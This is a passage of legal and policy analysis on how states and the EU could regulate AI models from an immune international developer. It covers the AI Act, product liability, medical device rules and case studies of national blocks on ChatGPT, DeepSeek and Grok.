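*Kadi* limits what any of these treaties could achieve. Yassin Abdullah Kadi was a Saudi businessman whose assets the EU froze in 2001 because a UN committee had listed him as an associate of al-Qaeda. Nobody showed him the evidence or gave him a hearing. In 2008 the court annulled the freeze as it applied to him, but gave the EU up to three months to correct the procedure. It held that neither the UN Charter nor what are now Articles 216(2) and 351 could override the fundamental rights on which EU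 law rests.

A treaty could therefore excuse the organisation from publishing a summary of its training content, but it could not leave a Portuguese patient without any effective remedy for a violation of their rights, or let the organisation process health records without safeguards. The court can check whether a treaty respects these limits before the EU is bound by it. In 2017, at the European Parliament's request, it found that the EU could not conclude a draft agreement with Canada on airline passengers' data as written, because parts of the draft violated rights to privacy and data protection. Parliament could ask for the same check on an AI treaty.

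### A laboratory that the EU founds itself

The joint laboratory that CFG proposed would avoid most of these questions. The Council would create it under the TFEU as a joint undertaking, so it could not use a treaty with outside states to escape the AI Act. Under Recital 23, EU bodies should follow the Act when they provide or use AI systems, and the Act's definition of a provider is broad enough to cover them when they provide models.

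National authorities would nevertheless have less direct power over this laboratory than over a foreign company. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the AI systems that EU institutions supply or use, and can fine those institutions up to €1.5 million for a banned practice and €750,000 for other breaches. The Commission would supervise the models. EU bodies also have some immunity, and a German authority would need permission from the EU's highest court to seize the laboratory's property.

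The Commission would also have a conflict of interest. It would probably be a founding member and major funder, as it is in the joint undertaking for Europe's supercomputers, so it would have to decide whether to restrict a model it had helped pay for. Licensing, which CFG prefers, would help because licensees would be ordinary companies under national supervision.

### One model offered in Germany

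Suppose a treaty organisation based in Singapore trains a model with 10^26 FLOP and releases it in the EU in March 2028. The treaty doesn't mention deployment. A logistics company in Hamburg wants to use the model to rank job applicants, a use the Act classes as high-risk. The German government plans to make the Federal Network Agency, which also regulates telecoms and energy, the main national authority for the Act.

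| Release route | Provider | Who can act | What they can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own online service | The organisation, for both the model and the chatbot | The AI Office | Documents, access, corrections, restriction or withdrawal |
| EU licensee with its own brand | The organisation for the model, the licensee for the product | The AI Office on the model, the Federal Network Agency on the product | The agency can order the licensee to fix, withdraw or recall the product |
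| Published weights | The organisation for the model, any firm that builds a product for that product | The AI Office on the model, the agency on most products | The AI Office can request an end to distribution, and the agency can order firms to withdraw products |

The table shows who has authority under the Act, though the organisation could still plead immunity against the AI Office's orders.

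With the online service, the agency couldn't act against the chatbot itself. But if the Hamburg company turned a general chatbot into a recruitment tool, Article 25 would make the company the provider of a new high-risk system. The model and the system would then have different providers, so the agency could order the company to stop.

The organisation would normally have to help the company comply by supplying documents and technical access for testing. The amended Article 25 removes this duty if the organisation has "clearly specified" that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A single line in its terms of use might be enough, and without that help the company would have little chance of meeting the requirements.

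Which authority supervises a licensee's product could depend on the name it is sold under. If the licensee used the organisation's name, the organisation would probably count as the provider of both the model and the system, and the AI Office would take over supervision. A German government that wanted its own agency to supervise the product should therefore insist that licensees use their own brands.

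Fine-tuning would seldom make the licensee the provider of the model. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that this happens only when the extra training uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original model. For this model, that would be about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, or 33 times MAGIC's threshold, so an exclusive right like MAGIC's would forbid the training before it reached that amount.

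The agency would also need information about the model to judge the licensee's product. If it couldn't get this itself, it could ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant. The AI Office might have nothing to pass on if the organisation had claimed immunity. The licensee's contract may be a better source, because the Act requires the supplier of a model and the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing on the information and access the provider needs.

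If the agency provisionally banned the licensee's product and another country objected, the Commission could take six months to decide, and the ban would apply in the meantime. With a new model released every four months, the ban could keep that version out of Germany for most of its useful life, even if the Commission ruled against the agency.

The authorities would have the least control if the organisation published the model's weights. The Act exempts openly released models from some paperwork, but not if they pose systemic risk, so the organisation would keep all its duties. The Commission could ask it to take down its download page but could not retrieve copies already downloaded. The agency could act against a German firm's recruitment tool, but not against a person who ran the model for private purposes, because that person is not a deployer under the Act.

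The organisation might try to avoid the Act by publishing the weights with a notice that clearly excluded the EU. Under the Commission's guidelines, a German firm that still built a product on them and sold it in the EU would become the provider of the model as well as the product. The firm would then have to document training it had never seen, which took place in Singapore.

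## Consumer protection, liability and sector rules outside the AI Act

The AI Act can make a German firm answer for training it never saw, and companies often face similar responsibility under other laws. Consumer law, product liability and the rules for banks and medical devices mostly apply to whoever sells or uses a product, even if someone else made its most important part. A country could therefore control much of what people do with an international developer's model without contacting the developer.

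Nobody seems to have written about how these laws would apply to an international developer, so what follows on that question is inference.

### Misleading claims and unfair practices

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and its tests for both are the same whoever built the technology. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits.

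The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of shops to spot suspected shoplifters, and the system produced thousands of false matches. Staff followed innocent customers or accused them in front of their families. Rite Aid had bought the technology from outside suppliers, and one supplier's contract disclaimed any responsibility for its accuracy. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) blamed Rite Aid for not testing the system or asking about its accuracy, and in December 2023 the company accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for security.

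The FTC might have more trouble acting against the developer itself, even leaving immunity aside. It can act only against companies that do business for their own or their members' profit. MacAskill's organisation, which pays its shareholders, would probably qualify, but a non-profit laboratory might not. The FTC has also become more reluctant to blame the maker of a tool for what its users could do. In 2024 it accused Rytr, an AI writing service, of giving people the means to produce fake customer reviews, but it set aside the resulting order in December 2025.

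The closest EU equivalent is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which national authorities and courts enforce against any "trader" that misleads or pressures consumers. In 2013 the EU's highest court held that a German public health insurance fund could be a trader. The fund, which had published misleading warnings about what would happen to members who left, argued that it was a public body with a task in the public interest, but the court ruled that this made no difference. A treaty organisation that advertised its chatbot to Europeans would probably be a trader too, though it could still plead immunity against any penalty.

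### Who pays when a model injures someone

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) lets an injured person claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless. They must still prove the defect, the damage, and that one caused the other. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for member states to put the directive into national law. The new rules cover products that go on the market after that date, and the 1985 directive still covers earlier ones.

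The directive now counts software as a product, whether it runs on the user's device or is accessed over the internet, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. It applies only to commercial supply, but that includes free products and products made for a publicly funded service. An international developer that gave its model to public hospitals would therefore find it harder under the directive than under the AI Act to argue that its activity wasn't commercial.

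If a firm builds a defective component into its product, the injured person can claim full compensation from either the firm or the component's maker. An international developer whose model runs inside another company's product would be a component maker. It could avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the product's design or from the firm's instructions to the developer. A licensee that substantially modified the model without the developer's agreement would itself become a manufacturer.

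When a manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also claim from the importer or from the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If there is neither, the company that stores and ships the product may be liable, but a model supplied online doesn't need such a company. The directive defines an authorised representative as anyone in the EU with a written mandate to carry out specified tasks for a manufacturer, which seems to include the representative that the developer would have to appoint under the AI Act. If so, the representative could owe compensation to every European whom the model injured, and neither a contract nor national law could cap the amount. The developer might struggle to find a representative unless it promised to cover that compensation.

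Published weights are harder to classify. The directive does not treat information, such as an e-book or bare source code, as a product, and the developer could argue that a file of numbers is only information. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. If a firm puts such software into a product it sells, the firm is liable instead of the software's author. Local firms might therefore be liable for defects in weights that another organisation released as a public service.

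The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of personal files. It gives no compensation for discrimination, invasion of privacy or purely financial loss. Someone who lost a house sale because a model wrongly rejected their mortgage application would need to claim under other law.

### Bank lending

Lending rules apply to the bank. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulations, a lender that rejects an applicant must give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Stating that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. A bank that used the international developer's model to assess loans would have to find out why the model had recommended a rejection. If the bank couldn't find out, it could not lawfully use that recommendation.

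EU borrowers gained a similar right on 20 November 2026, when new consumer credit rules began to apply. If a lender assesses their creditworthiness automatically, they can ask for a clear explanation and for a human to review the decision. The bank does not need a licence for the model itself in either case. By contrast, a firm often needs approval before it can sell a medical device.

### A hospital buys a diagnostic tool

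Suppose a firm in Porto uses the international developer's model, through its online service, to build a tool that looks for signs of lung cancer in X-rays, and a hospital in Lisbon wants to buy it. The AI Act's rules for high-risk medical devices don't apply until August 2028, but EU device law already applies. Software that informs a diagnosis normally falls into at least the second-lowest of four risk classes, so the firm needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that governments authorise to check products. To get one, the firm must submit its design documents, risk analysis and clinical evidence.

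Once the tool is on sale, Infarmed, the Portuguese authority for medicines and devices, can demand documents and samples, inspect the firm without warning, and order it to correct or withdraw the tool if it is dangerous. EU device law also provides for inspections of a manufacturer's suppliers. In this case the supplier is in Singapore and its premises are inviolable, so Infarmed would have to get what it needed from the firm in Porto.

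The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers this kind of dependence in detail in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on which it asked for comments in August 2026. According to the FDA, the director of its devices centre hopes the resulting approach could become a model for regulators elsewhere. The paper isn't guidance, and Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy may be months or years away.

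The FDA starts from the position that the device manufacturer must evaluate the finished device, whoever made the model inside it. The agency is considering two stages of testing before sale. The manufacturer would first run the device through a fixed set of tests, with pass marks chosen in advance, and then confirm the results in conditions like those in a clinic. For example, it could run the device on real patients' scans without showing doctors the output.

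The device can later change because the firm updates it or because the developer updates the model (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). The FDA asks how contracts and technical controls could help firms detect and handle changes to the model. It also suggests repeating the original tests after each change. According to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), the ideas for testing before sale appear to fit the agency's existing procedures, while those for monitoring afterwards may need new legal powers.

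According to MedTech Dive, a device firm using another company's model may not know how the model works, and the FDA may not either. The FDA has proposed letting the model's developer voluntarily submit a confidential "master file" directly to the agency. A lawyer quoted in Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026) compares this to a supplier telling the FDA how it makes gel capsules without showing the drug company the recipe. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the file could describe the model's design, the origin of its training data, its known failures, its results for different patient groups, and the developer's promises about updates. The file would not clear the model for any medical use, and the device firm would still have to prove that its own product was safe.

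A master file would suit an organisation with immunity, because nobody would have to enter its premises or compel it to do anything. It would also give the organisation some power over local firms. Each firm would need the organisation's permission to rely on the file, and the organisation could grant it to one firm and refuse it to a rival.

The Porto firm would need much the same information. The last column of the table is an inference about what the firm could do without the developer's help.

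| Evidence from the developer | Why the firm needs it | What the firm could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Which medical images the model trained on | A model may do unusually well on images it has already seen | Test on new X-rays taken after the training ended |
| Known failures | To write warnings and decide when a radiologist must check the result | Look for them itself, and probably miss rare ones |
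| Results by age, sex and ethnic group | The tool may work less well for some patients | Test each group separately, which takes many more X-rays |
| Notice of updates and access to the old version | The certificate covers the tool that the firm tested | Rerun a fixed set of X-rays every day and stop the service if the results change |

If the developer refused to supply any of this, neither Infarmed nor the notified body would have a practical way to compel it. The notified body could refuse the certificate if the firm's own tests left too many questions open, in which case the hospital would have no tool and the developer would lose one customer.

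### If the tool misses a tumour

Suppose the firm gets its certificate and the hospital uses the tool, but the tool misses a tumour it should have found. The patient's cancer gets worse, and they sue the firm. Under the EU liability directive, a court can order the firm to disclose relevant evidence it holds. If the firm fails to do so, the court must presume that the tool was defective.

The firm can't disclose what the developer never gave it, so that presumption might not apply. But if technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the patient could rely on another presumption. They need only show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely, and the court must then presume it. The firm may try to rebut the presumption, but its best evidence would be on a server in Singapore. It would therefore pay damages because of the developer's secrecy, and would probably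 struggle to recover the money because of the developer's immunity.

The firm might also be liable for a defect introduced by a silent update. Manufacturers remain liable for defects that appear after the sale if they come from software within their control, which includes updates they have consented to. The firm could argue that it never agreed to this particular update, but a court might find that it consented by choosing a service it knew the developer would keep changing. A careful firm would insist on a contract that kept the tested version running until it had checked the new one.

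### How legislators treated the World Bank's bonds

Member states could remove these obligations by exempting the international developer's models from ordinary law. They have already done something similar for the bonds that the World Bank sells to fund its loans.

A company that offers bonds to the American public must normally register them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and disclose its finances. The World Bank opened in June 1946 and needed to borrow from American investors. According to the SEC Historical Society's *The Imperial SEC?*, the SEC maintained from that year on that the Bank would have to register too. The Bank's president, John McCloy, replied that the statute by which the United States had joined the Bank was so inconsistent with the Securities Act of 1933 that it had partly repealed the Act. The SEC didn't accept this, but it relaxed some rules before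 the Bank's first sale in July 1947, when about 1,700 dealers sold $250 million of bonds.

Eugene Black, the American on the Bank's board, then asked for legislation. Louchheim (1948) passed his letter on to an SEC commissioner in *International Bank for Reconstruction and Development*. Black argued that Congress hadn't had an institution like the Bank in mind when it wrote the securities laws. He said that because the Bank sold through so many dealers, those laws restricted it more than they did a private company, while federal and state governments were exempt. He promised that the Bank would keep publishing a full prospectus anyway.

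Congress's 1949 compromise, the U.S. Code's *Securities issued by Bank as exempt securities*, exempts the Bank's bonds from registration but requires the Bank to file whatever reports the SEC considers appropriate. The SEC can suspend the exemption "at any time" for any or all of the bonds after consulting a council of senior officials. In 1990 Congress passed a similar exemption for the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, in the U.S. Code's *Exemption from securities laws for certain securities issued by Bank; reports required*.

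The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/1129* (2017) requires a prospectus for most securities offered to the public. It does not apply to bonds issued by EU member states or by public international bodies with at least one EU country as a member. Because these bonds are outside the regulation's scope, there is no exemption for an authority to suspend.

Defenders of national authority can infer from this history that ordinary law applies to an international organisation's products until legislators decide otherwise. If joining the Bank had been enough to displace the Securities Act, Congress wouldn't have needed to pass an exemption in 1949 or another in 1990. The argument is good but not conclusive. Legislators sometimes write an exemption to end a dispute without agreeing that the law applied before, and the courts don't seem to have ruled on McCloy's theory.

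Supporters of binding central approval can reply that governments are willing to exempt bodies they own, as Congress did in only three years. On this view, states that had paid for an international developer and voted on its releases would see little reason to require it to seek approval from their own device regulators as well.

Both inferences seem right, but the second doesn't carry over easily to AI. The Bank's founding agreement requires it to get a member's approval before borrowing in that member's market. The United States could therefore block a bond issue whatever the securities laws required, and it kept that power when it exempted the Bank's bonds from registration. None of the proposals for an international developer clearly gives each member such a veto over deployment. The exemption was also limited, since the general ban on fraud in selling securities still applied.

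Bonds are also much easier to exempt. Member governments have promised the World Bank capital if it can't repay its investors, but nothing comparable would protect a patient from a bad diagnosis. A closer copy of the American compromise would exempt the developer's models from national approval, require regular reports on their performance, and let the national regulator suspend the exemption for any model at any time. Only the EU, not a member state, could exempt the developer from the liability directive, because the directive forbids national laws that limit liability.

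### Whether it is enough to regulate users

National law easily reaches local firms, so a country may seem to need no power over the developer. Hospitals and banks know their patients and customers, and they can decline to buy a model that doesn't suit them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) urges the FDA to judge devices on how reliably and safely they perform specific clinical tasks rather than on general competence, and a firm can measure that performance without seeing inside the model.

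Testing needs enough cases to detect a change. Suppose the Porto firm's tool misses 5% of tumours, and an update to the model raises this to 8%. The firm tests the new version on X-rays known to show tumours, and sets its threshold so that it would wrongly flag an unchanged tool less than 5% of the time. With 100 X-rays, it would notice the change less than a third of the time. With 400, it would notice about 80% of the time. A specialist firm can manage a test of that size, but a small hospital probably can't. Even the firm learns only that the model has got worse, not why or how to fix it.

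Many of the people who would have to do this testing don't want the job. The FDA's paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and they gave conflicting advice. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers want technology companies to be responsible for the devices' safety, because the makers are best placed to evaluate them. Although the groups have an interest in avoiding liability, their argument is sound, and it applies equally to the Porto firm, which makes the tool but is only a customer for the model.

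The EU's highest court accepted a similar argument in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman whom a lender had turned down asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave only a general outline and replied that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. The court held that producing a score can be an automated decision under the GDPR if lenders rely on it heavily. The judges reasoned that borrowers would otherwise have no effective protection, because the lender generally doesn't have the information and the agency wouldn't have to give it. The same reasoning could apply to an international developer whose model scored loan applicants, if EU data protection law covers that developer.

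An exclusive right makes the problem worse, because a firm that can't get answers from the developer can't threaten to switch to a rival. Regulating users would let a country refuse particular uses of a model, but would do little to get the country a better model.

It would also miss people who use the model directly. A man in Lisbon could upload his X-ray to the developer's chatbot and ask whether he should see a doctor. If the developer didn't offer the chatbot for medical purposes, medical device law probably wouldn't apply to it. No hospital or notified body would have checked the answer, and if it was wrong, he could only claim compensation afterwards.

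## Whether a country could make a refusal effective

To stop the man in Lisbon from asking the developer's chatbot about his X-ray, a regulator would probably have to cut off the chatbot for everyone in Portugal. Even if the treaty and EU law allowed Portugal to do that, it would still need a way to keep people from using the model, or enough bargaining power to get the developer to change it.

Authorities that have blocked AI chatbots since 2023 were much more successful at getting changes made than at stopping people from using the chatbots. Those chatbots all came from companies, and no named author has worked out how a similar block would work against an international developer, so the comparisons with such a developer here are inferences.

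### What a regulator can cut off

The simplest way for a regulator to restrict an online service is to order the developer to block users in the country, most of whom it can recognise by their internet addresses, phone numbers or bank cards. Immunity would prevent a court from enforcing the order, though the developer might obey it anyway. If it didn't, the regulator would have to turn to the companies between the developer and the user.

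| Tool | What it can stop | How people get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Order to the developer to turn away local users | Most use of the online service, if the developer cooperates | A virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country |
| Order to internet providers to block the service | Ordinary access to the website and app | A VPN, or another company's app that runs on the same model |
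| Removal from the country's app stores | New downloads | The website, a copy already on the phone, or a foreign app-store account |
| Order to banks and card companies to refuse payments | Paid subscriptions | Free accounts, or payment through someone abroad |
| Ban on public bodies buying the model | Official use in hospitals, schools and ministries | Staff using it on their own phones |
| Licensing rules and fines for local firms | Use in products that firms sell openly | Buying from a firm abroad |

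A regulator can deal with a licensee directly, and it keeps some control even when a model's weights are published. The strongest models need expensive hardware, so most people would depend on a company to run them, and the regulator could block that company like any other online service.

Blocking a service also does more damage as more products depend on it. If a hospital's booking software and the tax office's helpline send requests to the same servers, an internet block breaks them too.

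### ChatGPT in Italy

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an emergency order against OpenAI, ChatGPT's maker. DataGuidance's *Garante bans ChatGPT due to data protection violations* lists five articles of the GDPR that the Garante believed OpenAI had broken. The order used a power under the same regulation to limit the processing of personal data. A chatbot can't answer without processing what the user types, so the order amounted to a shutdown. OpenAI carried it out itself by blocking users in Italy, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

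The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set out its conditions for lifting the block as nine measures, seven of them due by 30 April. OpenAI had to explain how it used people's data for training, and give people in Italy a way to object and to have false information about them corrected or erased. It could no longer cite its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and it had to ask users their age. An information campaign in the Italian media and a plan for real age checks were due in May. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after four weeks (Privacy Laws & Business, *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*).

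*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) measured the block's effect on programmers by comparing over 8,000 users of GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, in Italy, Austria and France. In the first two working days of the block, Italian users who belonged to an organisation became about half as likely to release a finished piece of software, but the effect then disappeared. Google searches about VPNs in Italy rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale on the first working day, and use of hidden entry points to Tor, a network that hides users' locations, rose by about 9% over the week.

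The figure of one half is less dramatic than it sounds, because only about 2.4% of these programmers released anything on a given day. The block also had no clear effect on their total activity or on programmers without an organisation. A later paper, *Beyond Code* (2025), found an immediate 8.7% fall in productivity and noted that VPN use makes such estimates too low. Kreitmeir and Raschky plausibly attribute the quick recovery to people getting round the block, but they couldn't observe who was still using ChatGPT. Some programmers may instead have gone back to working without it, as they had a few months earlier.

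The Garante was less successful when it tried to punish OpenAI. In November 2024 it fined the company €15 million for several breaches, including failing to run the information campaign properly, and ordered a new six-month campaign. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026 without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR, a company with an establishment in one EU country deals mainly with that country's authority. Ireland's authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in February 2024, and the court held that the Garante should have handed over the case then. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* notes that other European authorities had handed over theirs.

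National authorities can still take urgent measures, as the law firm ADVANT Nctm explains in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026). A regulator may therefore be able to block a service quickly but lose jurisdiction over the case before it can impose a penalty. *Establish, Then Escape?*, a commentary on the judgment, doubts that Ireland has any power over what OpenAI did before it had an Irish establishment. If Ireland has none, no regulator could punish that conduct. If the GDPR applied to an international developer, the developer could get the same result by opening an office in Dublin while Portugal was still investigating.

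### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

The Chinese company DeepSeek is a closer comparison for an organisation with immunity, because it had no offices outside China and denied that European data law applied to it. When the Garante asked about its chatbot on 28 January 2025, DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to. It also removed its app from the Italian app stores.

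In its *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025*, the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy immediately. Its reasons included an inadequate privacy policy, the storage of data in China and the lack of a representative in the EU. It also recorded that the website still worked and that registered users could log in. It addressed the order only to DeepSeek, not to internet providers.

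More than ten months later, on 10 December 2025, officials at Italy's competition and consumer authority (AGCM) typed "Ciao, come stai?" into DeepSeek and got a friendly answer. They were investigating whether it adequately warned users about hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. The following week, the authority accepted commitments from the company (AGCM, 2025). DeepSeek promised permanent warnings in Italian, a full Italian translation of its terms of use and technical work to reduce hallucinations. It had 90 days to put these measures in place. AGCM described the translation as the first national version of the site anywhere. The authority also obtained similar commitments from the French company Mistral and a chatbot service called NOVA AI, again without finding that anyone had broken the law (AGCM, *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information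 on "hallucination" risks*, 2026).

One Italian authority had ordered DeepSeek to stop serving Italians, with limited success. The consumer authority asked for much less, only a few lines of text that DeepSeek could easily add, but it persuaded a company with no property in Italy to improve its product for Italian users.

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission took a softer approach from the start, recommending that DeepSeek suspend its app. DeepSeek halted new downloads from 15 February 2025. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that people who already had the app could keep using it and that the website stayed open. The commission found that DeepSeek had sent what users typed to a subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, without telling the users or getting their consent.

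Downloads resumed on 28 April, after 72 days. DeepSeek had published a privacy policy in Korean, named the foreign companies that received data and let users opt out of having their data used for training. The commission had also told it to delete the data already sent to the subsidiary, but let the app return without waiting for proof; an official quoted in Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* could not yet confirm the deletion. The commission regarded the timing of the return as DeepSeek's own choice, according to The Sun Malaysia's *DeepSeek available to download again in South Korea after suspension*.

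It is hard to know how much the suspension reduced use. Daily installations had already fallen from 171,257 on 28 January to 20,452 on 4 February, according to Bloomingbit, as initial excitement faded and government bodies began to restrict the app. Asia Business Daily's *"Untrustworthy DeepSeek" Ban Spreads* credited the restrictions with helping ChatGPT pass two million weekly users on mobile phones in South Korea. But ChatGPT passed that mark in the week ending 9 February, before the suspension began, so only the earlier restrictions could have contributed.

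### Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, because people were using it to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Indonesia acted first, on 10 January, citing the risk of AI-generated pornography, as Nangoy (2026) reported in *Indonesia becomes first country to block xAI tool Grok*. Malaysia's communications regulator followed a day later, citing repeated use of Grok to produce unlawful material, including manipulated images of women and minors, according to the summary in Digital Policy Alert's *Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission issued temporary access restriction against Grok*.

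Malaysia appointed solicitors to begin legal proceedings, and lifted its block after nearly two weeks, once the platform had confirmed new safeguards, according to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026). On 1 February, Indonesia announced that Grok could return conditionally. X Corp, whose social network carries Grok, had promised in writing to obey local law and had restricted some features, Republic World (2026) reported. Indonesia's ministry warned that it would keep checking and could block Grok again. The date of the Indonesian restoration is uncertain, because ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026) reported on 26 January that Grok was back in all three countries. There seems to be no measurement of how many people kept using Grok through a VPN during the blocks.

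The governments got changes within about three weeks, although pressure from British and other regulators, who were pursuing X over the same images, also contributed. The fault was also easy to isolate, because a company can restrict an image tool overnight and leave everything else running. Bad dosing advice in Swahili is harder to switch off separately, and fixing it might take months of extra training.

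In July 2025, a Turkish court took a narrower approach and blocked some of Grok's posts on X for insulting the country's founder, its president and religious values, according to Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025). Turkish courts have also blocked at least 12 posts on national security and public order grounds, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey blocks at least 12 Grok posts on national security grounds*. Courts can do this only because Grok answers people publicly on X. A private chat has no page to block, and the next person who asks may get the same answer. The Turkish orders also show that the tools a government uses to protect patients can be used to shield its president from criticism.

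### When there is only one supplier

OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI all had competitors. South Koreans who couldn't download DeepSeek could use ChatGPT, so the regulator could wait 72 days without leaving them with no chatbot, while DeepSeek risked losing those users for good. If an international developer had the exclusive right to train the strongest models, a country that refused them would have no equivalent to use instead, and the developer would have less reason to fear losing users to a competitor.

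The refusing country's hospitals and firms would have to use weaker models that fall below the training threshold, or an older model from the same developer. They would complain to their government sooner and more loudly than Italian programmers did in 2023, and more of them would find ways around the block. The developer would lose income during the refusal, but most of its customers would return afterwards because they would have no comparable alternative. It would therefore be under less pressure to give way.

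The same lack of competition makes an outside check more valuable. A company whose chatbot gives poor medical advice in Portuguese may lose customers to a rival that does better, which gives it a reason to fix the problem before any regulator asks. A sole supplier could leave the fault in place for years without losing many customers. The country would then need its regulator more, but with Kuner's soft enforcement also weakened, the regulator would have less power to get the fault fixed.

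Members could use the treaty to restore some of the balance. The most useful clause would probably keep the previous version running for any country that refused the next one, as well as for countries still reviewing it. A country that refused would then give up only the new version's improvements, so it would be able to wait for a fault to be fixed.

### Retaliation and coalitions

The other members might also punish a refusal, and MacAskill's draft would let a large enough majority vote to do so if it thought the refusal broke an agreement. Withholding the refused model would not punish the country, so the majority would have to take away something the country still wanted, such as its votes, its share of the profits, early access to the next model, or the older model already running in its hospitals. The US order on Claude Mythos 5 showed that access can end quickly.

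A threat like that could make a small country give up a well-founded refusal. The treaty could forbid any penalty for a refusal that came with published reasons, and let arbitrators decide whether the reasons were genuine. Without such a clause, the countries with the fewest votes would be the easiest to punish, and the developer would often have tested its model least in their languages and hospitals.

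Countries would have more bargaining power if they refused together. If Kenya accounts for 0.5% of the developer's income, its refusal alone is a nuisance, but 20 countries with the same share account for 10%. Their bargaining power as customers doesn't depend on votes, so a group without enough board votes to block a release might still make it unprofitable. They would need to agree on the fault they wanted fixed, and a country that badly needed the model would be tempted to settle early.

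Data protection authorities already have some of what they would need to form a coalition. South Korea's commission said in 2025 that it would strengthen the cooperation among national authorities that had begun over DeepSeek through the Global Privacy Assembly, which has 148 member organisations from 95 countries, according to Asia Business Daily. In Europe, *Establish, Then Escape?* counts a dozen authorities that have been investigating DeepSeek in parallel. These investigations do not yet amount to a coalition, so DeepSeek could still negotiate with each authority separately. Under the Rome court's reasoning, it could also end all the unfinished European cases by opening an office in one EU country.

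### How long a delay is worth its cost

A regulator that can delay a model still has to decide for how long. Suppose a review takes *d* days and has a probability *p* of finding a serious local fault that would otherwise go unnoticed. *H* is the cost of the harm the fault would do before anyone discovered it, and *b* is the benefit the country gives up each day by using its best alternative instead. If finding the fault prevents all the harm, the delay is worth its cost when

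*p* × *H* > *b* × *d*

The longest worthwhile delay is therefore *pH*/*b* days. The numbers in the following table are illustrative. They assume that a serious fault would cost the country $900 million, and that a full review with no earlier work to rely on has a 10% chance of finding one.

| Situation | Daily benefit forgone | Chance of catching a new fault | Longest worthwhile delay |
|---|---|---|---|
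| Good rival models are available | $1 million | 10% | 90 days |
| One supplier, no earlier review | $3 million | 10% | 30 days |
| One supplier, after a review by a neighbour with the same language and similar hospitals | $3 million | 3% | 9 days |
| One supplier, after a review by a distant country | $3 million | 9% | 27 days |

WHO's 90-day limit for registering a medicine would just fit the first case, but it would be three times as long as the limit with a sole supplier. If the lack of competition also made the developer careless, the chance of finding a fault might be 20% rather than 10%, which would raise the limit in the second row to 60 days.

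An earlier review by another country shortens the longest delay worth accepting, because it has already found some of the faults. The more similar the two countries are, the larger this effect. In this example, the neighbour's review would have caught 70% of the faults that matter locally, and the distant country's 10%. A short local review could still be worthwhile after the neighbour's, because a regulator that started from the neighbour's test questions and results might finish in a week, within the nine-day limit.

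The formula gives the longest delay that would pay for itself, but the best review is usually shorter because testers tend to find the obvious faults early. With one supplier and a $900 million harm, a review should stop once another day would raise the chance of finding a fault by less than a third of a percentage point.

VPN use does not change the longest worthwhile delay if the people who get round the block are typical of other users. If a third of users get round it, for example, the country loses a third less benefit but also prevents a third less harm. Those users do waste some time getting round the block, as the Italian programmers may have done.

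A country can often do better by delaying only the riskiest uses. Suppose hospitals account for a tenth of the model's daily benefit and two-thirds of the expected harm. With one supplier and no earlier review, a delay confined to hospitals costs $300,000 a day and protects against $60 million of expected harm, so it can be worthwhile for up to 200 days, compared with 30 for a delay that covers everyone. It is also much easier to enforce, because hospitals are local and answer to the health ministry, and most would obey an order without anyone having to block a website.
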